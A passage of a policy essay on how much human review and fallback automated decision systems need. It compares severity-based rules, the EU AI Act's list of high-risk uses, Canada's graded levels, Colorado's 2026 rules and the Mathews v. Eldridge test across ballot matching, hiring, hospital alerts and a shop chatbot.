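Suppose the rent agency has logged 40 failures. Thirty-four were repeated problems, such as misread payslips, and each of the other six was the only one of its kind. The estimate is that 6/40, or about 15%, of the next failures will be of a kind the agency has never recorded. A rule limited to known faults would not cover them.

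The true share could easily be higher. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, but they change when the developer updates the software or a substation catches fire. It also counts only failures that someone noticed and logged. It measures how often new kinds of failure occur, but not how much harm they do.

### Severity instead of a list of faults

A legislature could instead base the requirement on how severe the harm from a failure could be, whatever its cause. The rent agency can see that tenants would miss their rent if its software stopped, even without knowing why it might stop. It only needs to ask what would happen to a tenant if the software gave her a wrong answer, gave her no answer today, or stayed off for a month. For Waymo, the equivalent question would have been what the city would do if a few hundred cars stopped at once, for any reason.

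This is a better rule for fallbacks, but it also depends on foresight. A stationary car is usually just a nuisance, but it can block an ambulance, and someone has to anticipate that. However, people can imagine a way for almost any system to cause a disaster. For example, a tool that drafts birthday speeches could write an insult that triggers a guest's heart attack. A workable rule would count harms that follow from the system's ordinary job and leave out those that need a string of coincidences.

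Severity also differs between people. A week's delay in a rent supplement matters little to a tenant with savings but could lead to eviction for a tenant without them. The agency should plan for tenants without savings, since many people who receive the supplement will have none.

Another objection is that a rule based on severity treats a reliable system and an unreliable one alike. Requiring the same human consideration for both would be wasteful because, as calculated earlier, reviewers can do more harm than good when errors are very rare. But a good record is weaker evidence about outages and new kinds of fault, which may not have happened yet. It makes sense to base the requirement for a fallback on severity, and to use the known faults to design and test the fallback and set the level of routine review. Systems that can do little harm would still need an address for reporting problems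 and someone with permission to switch them off, which even a small shop can manage.

### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act sets its scope mainly by listing uses. Annex III names eight areas in which it treats certain systems as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The main attraction of a list is certainty. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, can find that use listed in the annex.

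A listed system is not considered high-risk if its developer can show that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

A list also reflects the uses its drafters had in mind. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems meant to influence an election or how people vote, but software that matches signatures on postal ballots isn't meant to do either. The biometrics entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be. Signature matching therefore appears to fall outside the annex, even though a mistake can deprive someone of her vote. The European Commission can add uses, but only after it has recognised the problem and completed a formal procedure.

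The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Earlier this year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a person refused a benefit by an Annex III system can't rely on the Act's duties on stop buttons, human oversight or impact assessments.

### Effects and graded levels

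The Blueprint and Article 22 of the GDPR define their scope by the effect on the person. This approach covers uses that nobody thought to list, such as Colorado's identity check for unemployment benefits.

The weakness is that the organisation usually judges its own system's effect before launch, when it has a strong incentive to call the effect small. For example, some US agencies took systems out of the high-impact category in 2026, and an outsider would have trouble telling which of them were right to do so. The effect can also depend on how people use the system, as when a claimant believes a chatbot that wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify.

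Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels by how severe and reversible their effects are. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any impact is brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate effects that people can probably reverse in the short term. Level III effects are high and hard to reverse, and level IV effects are very high and permanent. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

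Grading suits human consideration because it saves staff for the decisions that matter most. But the Canadian levels come from a questionnaire score, and a small change in the score can remove the requirement for a person. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available marks for mitigation may deduct 15% from its score, so a system that scores 58% falls to about 49%, which is level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision, partly because it answered the questions about its safeguards well. If one of those safeguards was a human decision-maker, the department could earn credit for having one and then remove that person, although it should then answer the questionnaire again.

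The directive also requires contingency plans only at the top two levels, which is harder to defend because an outage affects everyone at once. A single late decision on a small grant has a moderate, reversible effect, but 20,000 late decisions could force some small charities to close.

### Colorado's test of influence

Whether Colorado's law applies depends on the domain and on how much the software affected the decision. The Colorado General Assembly chose seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Within these, the law excludes clerical uses and covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the choices.

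Colorado's test is much broader than California's, under which the technology has to replace human judgement or come close to it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that in Colorado a tool need only "make, guide or assist" a decision. A landlord who reads a tenant-screening score and then makes his own decision may be covered in Colorado and exempt in California.

The legislature then excluded low-stakes and routine processes such as scheduling and customer service triage, along with advertising and content moderation. A chatbot that only gives information is outside the law if nobody markets it for consequential decisions and its terms forbid that use. The law doesn't apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms automatically count as compliant in their insurance business.

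The exclusion for fraud prevention is the most troubling. Michigan's MiDAS existed to detect fraud, so an agency running a similar system in Colorado would have a strong argument that the law didn't apply. A claimant could reply that stopping her benefit is an eligibility decision regardless of what prompted it, but she would have to win that argument before getting a review. Annex III would probably have covered MiDAS, because it includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

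The reason for the exclusion is that an agency that explains exactly how it caught someone teaches other fraudsters what to avoid. That justifies limiting explanations but not review, because a caseworker can ask a claimant which weeks she worked without revealing why the software picked her case.

Even for a covered decision, people have a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit depends on the deployer's costs, and the legislature did not say whether the harm to the person also counts. The attorney general's August draft rules gave severity more weight. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft reversed its presumption about human review for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. It also called for the deployer to delay the adverse outcome during the review where possible, much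 as *Goldberg* required for welfare payments. The attorney general's office revised the rules twice before adopting them.

### A presumption of influence

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters (Staney, 2026), quotes the main provisions. If an employer sees a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone before or during a decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision.

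The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including whether she independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own view. A decision that went against the software's output also counts in the employer's favour. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews each candidate, reads their work samples and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores. He can probably rebut it if he kept evidence of his review, but not if he simply hired the top name on the list.

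Under California's rules, an applicant would struggle to find out whether a reviewer had really considered her case. In Colorado, the employer, which holds the records, has to prove that the reviewer did. Those records could still be misleading, since a manager can log ten minutes on a file he barely read. An employer could also overrule the software occasionally to create evidence in its favor.

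When the presumption stands, the rules set deadlines that the law itself lacks. Staney reports that the deployer must confirm a request for human review within ten days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it. On a plain reading, that would rule out a second AI as the reviewer, and it might also rule out a tool like the one built for the Los Angeles court, which links each recommendation to a passage in the case file. It would be easier to justify banning tools that recommend an outcome than tools that find relevant passages.

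### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, opposed the presumption while the rules were in draft. The draft applied it when a decision-maker had reviewed an output about someone and the output was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the Chamber that this "conflates correlation with causation". A careful reviewer who reached the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption simply because both were right.

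Agreement between a tool and a recruiter is poor evidence by itself that one influenced the other. If each independently makes the right yes-or-no choice 90% of the time, they will still agree on 82% of candidates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

But a recruiter who has seen the score can't be sure it didn't affect her, and research on automation bias suggests it often does. She can avoid the problem by recording her own decision before she looks at the score. This would also give the employer good evidence, but it would save her little time.

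The Chamber wanted the department to remove the condition about agreement and rely on the quality of the review. The adopted text that Staney quotes drops that condition, but seeing the software's output is now enough to trigger the presumption. The presumption therefore seems to cover more decisions than it did in the draft, including those in which the recruiter disagreed with the software, although employers can rebut it in the way the Chamber preferred.

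Crenshaw also asked the department to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that only apply fixed criteria, such as an income limit, because they exercise no discretion. The department's first draft suggested that the law does cover them. In one example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a charity's software rejects an application for help with house-buying costs because the applicant's income exceeds $75,000, and the charity would have to tell her that this was the reason.

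Michigan's wage averaging was also a fixed rule, which is a good reason to disagree with the Chamber on this point. Even a sensible income limit can give the wrong result if, for example, someone enters the charity applicant's $58,000 income as $85,000. A person can check the figure in a minute, so including such tools in the law need not cost much.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer and children's groups called the draft rules on automated decisions a positive step but argued that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

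The rebuttal is one place where that could happen under the adopted rules. An employer that rebuts the presumption takes the decision outside the law, so the applicant loses her right to a notice and a review. This is reasonable if a person really considered her case. But the employer is the first to judge its own evidence, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to ask whether software was involved. A short notice to everyone the software scored would solve much of this problem at little cost.

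Businesses also wanted more time to comply. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and dismissed the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" as non-binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar worries from technology and banking groups. They have a point, since the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before they take effect, which leaves employers little time to train reviewers.

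### The xAI lawsuit

In practice, a lawsuit will probably give companies more time. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, from 2024, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed, among other things, that the law burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied people equal protection. The Justice Department argued that the law compelled discrimination.

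The state repealed that law in May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. The claim about compelled discrimination may be weaker now, because the new law mostly requires notices, correction and review. A claim of vagueness could be easier to adapt, given phrases like "commercially reasonable".

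The case survived the repeal because an April order by the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) covers rules made under the old law or any replacement. The order gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. Counted from 19 November, the deadline would be 17 December 2026. But Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted and not yet final, so the deadline may fall later.

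Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state can't investigate or penalize companies for violations that occur up to the 14th day after the court rules on the injunction. The law still takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only the attorney general can enforce it, so a job applicant who asks for a review that January and gets no reply will have no recourse under it. She keeps her rights under older laws, such as those against discrimination.

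### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts have long had to decide how much procedure a decision requires. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government had to offer George Eldridge a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost.

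Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, did not depend on financial need, and that decisions based mainly on doctors' reports carried less risk of error. He could have a hearing after his benefits stopped and would receive back pay if he won.

The test only binds government, but any organisation can use it as a way of thinking. In rough mathematical form, an extra safeguard is worth having if

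H × d > C

where H is the harm of a mistake, d is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, and C is the cost of the safeguard in each case. Judges don't calculate this, and a vote or a home has no agreed price. But dividing C by d shows how large the harm would have to be to justify the cost, and sometimes the answer is so small that nobody needs to argue about the price.

The second factor depends on evidence that can be hard to interpret. In *Mathews*, the two sides' figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only certain appeals. The Court gave neither figure much weight. Anyone who applies the test to software will face the same problem with overturn rates.

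The Court also wrote that procedures should suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions. That principle works poorly for software whose mistakes are concentrated among a few people. If signature-matching software wrongly flags 1% of voters overall but 15% of those who recently changed their names, a procedure designed for the average voter will not adequately protect those with new names.

The test also misses unforeseen failures, because d is an estimate based on known mistakes. For a fallback, an organisation should therefore repeat the test assuming that the software has stopped or is wrong most of the time.

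The test is more useful for deciding when a person should act if it also covers reversibility and time pressure. The Court touched on reversibility when it mentioned back pay. A review afterwards may be enough if the organisation can fully undo a mistake; otherwise, the review should come first. When no reviewer could act before the harm occurs, the organisation needs a safe default or someone already present.

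### Four uses compared

**Ballot signature matching.** The private interest is a vote, which the voter cannot get back once officials certify the result. Additional safeguards are valuable because the voter can usually resolve a signature mismatch by confirming her identity. Suppose a 15-minute call costs $10 in staff time and reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting a flagged ballot from 60% to 10%. The call is worth making if a vote is worth more than $20.

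The difficulty is time. If software in a large county flags 4,000 of 200,000 ballots and officials clear 3,000 by eye, staff must contact the other 1,000 voters. That takes 250 hours, or about seven people working a five-day week. If the software fails and officials compare every signature by hand, at 30 seconds each, they need nearly 1,700 hours, or about 48 people for the same week. The county could borrow that many people from other departments if it had trained them beforehand. It could also start checking ballots as they arrive, so that fewer remain if the software fails near the deadline. Voters who want to avoid the software altogether need a way to vote in person or prove their identity by other means.

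An employer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, and its software rejects 1,800. If a recruiter paid $40 an hour spends three minutes on each rejection, the reviews cost $2 each, or $3,600 in total. If 5% of the rejections are wrong and she corrects half of those, or 45, reviewing every rejection is worthwhile when a wrongful rejection does more than $80 of harm.

The harm in that case is hard to measure, although review looks easy to justify. The applicant lost the chance of an interview, not a job, and if she gets the interview, someone else may lose one. The number of posts stays the same. Review gives better candidates a fair chance and lets the employer find out if its filter is rejecting, say, everyone with a gap in employment. The recruiter could learn that by reading a random sample of 200 rejections, which takes ten hours. She would also read any rejection that an applicant disputes.

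An employer can reverse a mistake until it fills the post, but Colorado's deadlines are too long for that. The employer may take 30 days to tell an applicant about the software and another 45 to complete a review, so she could wait 75 days, plus the time she takes to reply. Many employers would have filled the post by then. To change the outcome, a review has to finish before the interviews do. An outage is much less urgent because the employer can extend the closing date. The human alternative matters most to applicants whom the filter's format doesn't suit, such as a deaf candidate facing an automated voice interview.

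Hospital deterioration software monitors patients' pulse, breathing and other signs, and alerts staff when someone may be getting worse. The private interest is the patient's life, harm may be irreversible, and staff may have only minutes to act. An appeal would come too late, so a nurse or doctor has to examine the patient promptly after an alert, and must be free to act even when there is no alert.

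The more dangerous mistake is a missed alert, because it gives staff nothing to review. The fallback must therefore be running before anyone knows the software has failed. On most wards, the fallback is nurses checking patients at regular intervals. If they make their rounds every four hours, a missed deterioration could go unnoticed for that long. If the hospital extends the interval to eight hours because the software monitors patients continuously, it doubles the possible delay and weakens the fallback, even if the emergency plan stays the same.

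A seriously ill patient can't sensibly choose between the software and a nurse, so a separate human alternative makes little sense. But patients and relatives are often the first to notice a change in the patient's condition. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, they can call for an urgent review by a different team, even if the software hasn't raised an alert.

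When a shop's chatbot answers questions about sizes and deliveries, little is usually at stake, and the shop can put mistakes right with a refund. Customers need a telephone number or email address that reaches someone who can authorise that refund. If the chatbot fails, the shop can switch it off and display those contact details. Having staff approve each answer would cost far more than the mistakes.

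The answer changes if a customer asks the same chatbot whether a cake contains nuts. The chatbot then has a small chance of causing severe and irreversible harm within minutes, and neither a refund nor a next-day reply would help. The shop should have the chatbot show the ingredients label and refer the customer to staff if the label doesn't settle the matter. Because the risk varies with the question, a single rating for the whole system would be too strict for most conversations or too lax for this one.

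| Use | Human alternative | Human consideration | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot signature matching | Voting in person or another proof of identity, until voting closes | An official before any rejection, then contact with the voter in time to correct it | Comparison by hand, starting the same day |
| Hiring filter | Another way to apply, before the closing date | A sample of rejections, and any that applicants dispute, before interviews end | A pause in rejections and a later closing date, within days |
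| Hospital deterioration alert | None as a separate service, but patients and relatives can call for urgent help | A nurse or doctor at the bedside, within minutes | Regular checks by nurses, already running |
| Shop's chatbot | Telephone or email, by the next day | Disputed refunds within about a week; safety questions before the customer relies on an answer | Contact details in place of the chatbot, within the hour |

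Of these four uses, Colorado's law clearly covers only the hiring filter. It excludes the medical device and the ordinary chatbot, and its exclusion for identity verification probably covers signature matching. Annex III of the EU AI Act also clearly covers the filter and appears to miss the ballots, though the EU's rules for medical devices should bring in the hospital alert from 2028. Yet the ballots and the hospital alert are the uses where a person has to act fastest and a mistake is hardest to undo. A test based on effects would include both. Legislators could keep their lists for certainty and add a general clause for any system whose failure could cause serious harm before an ordinary review finishes.
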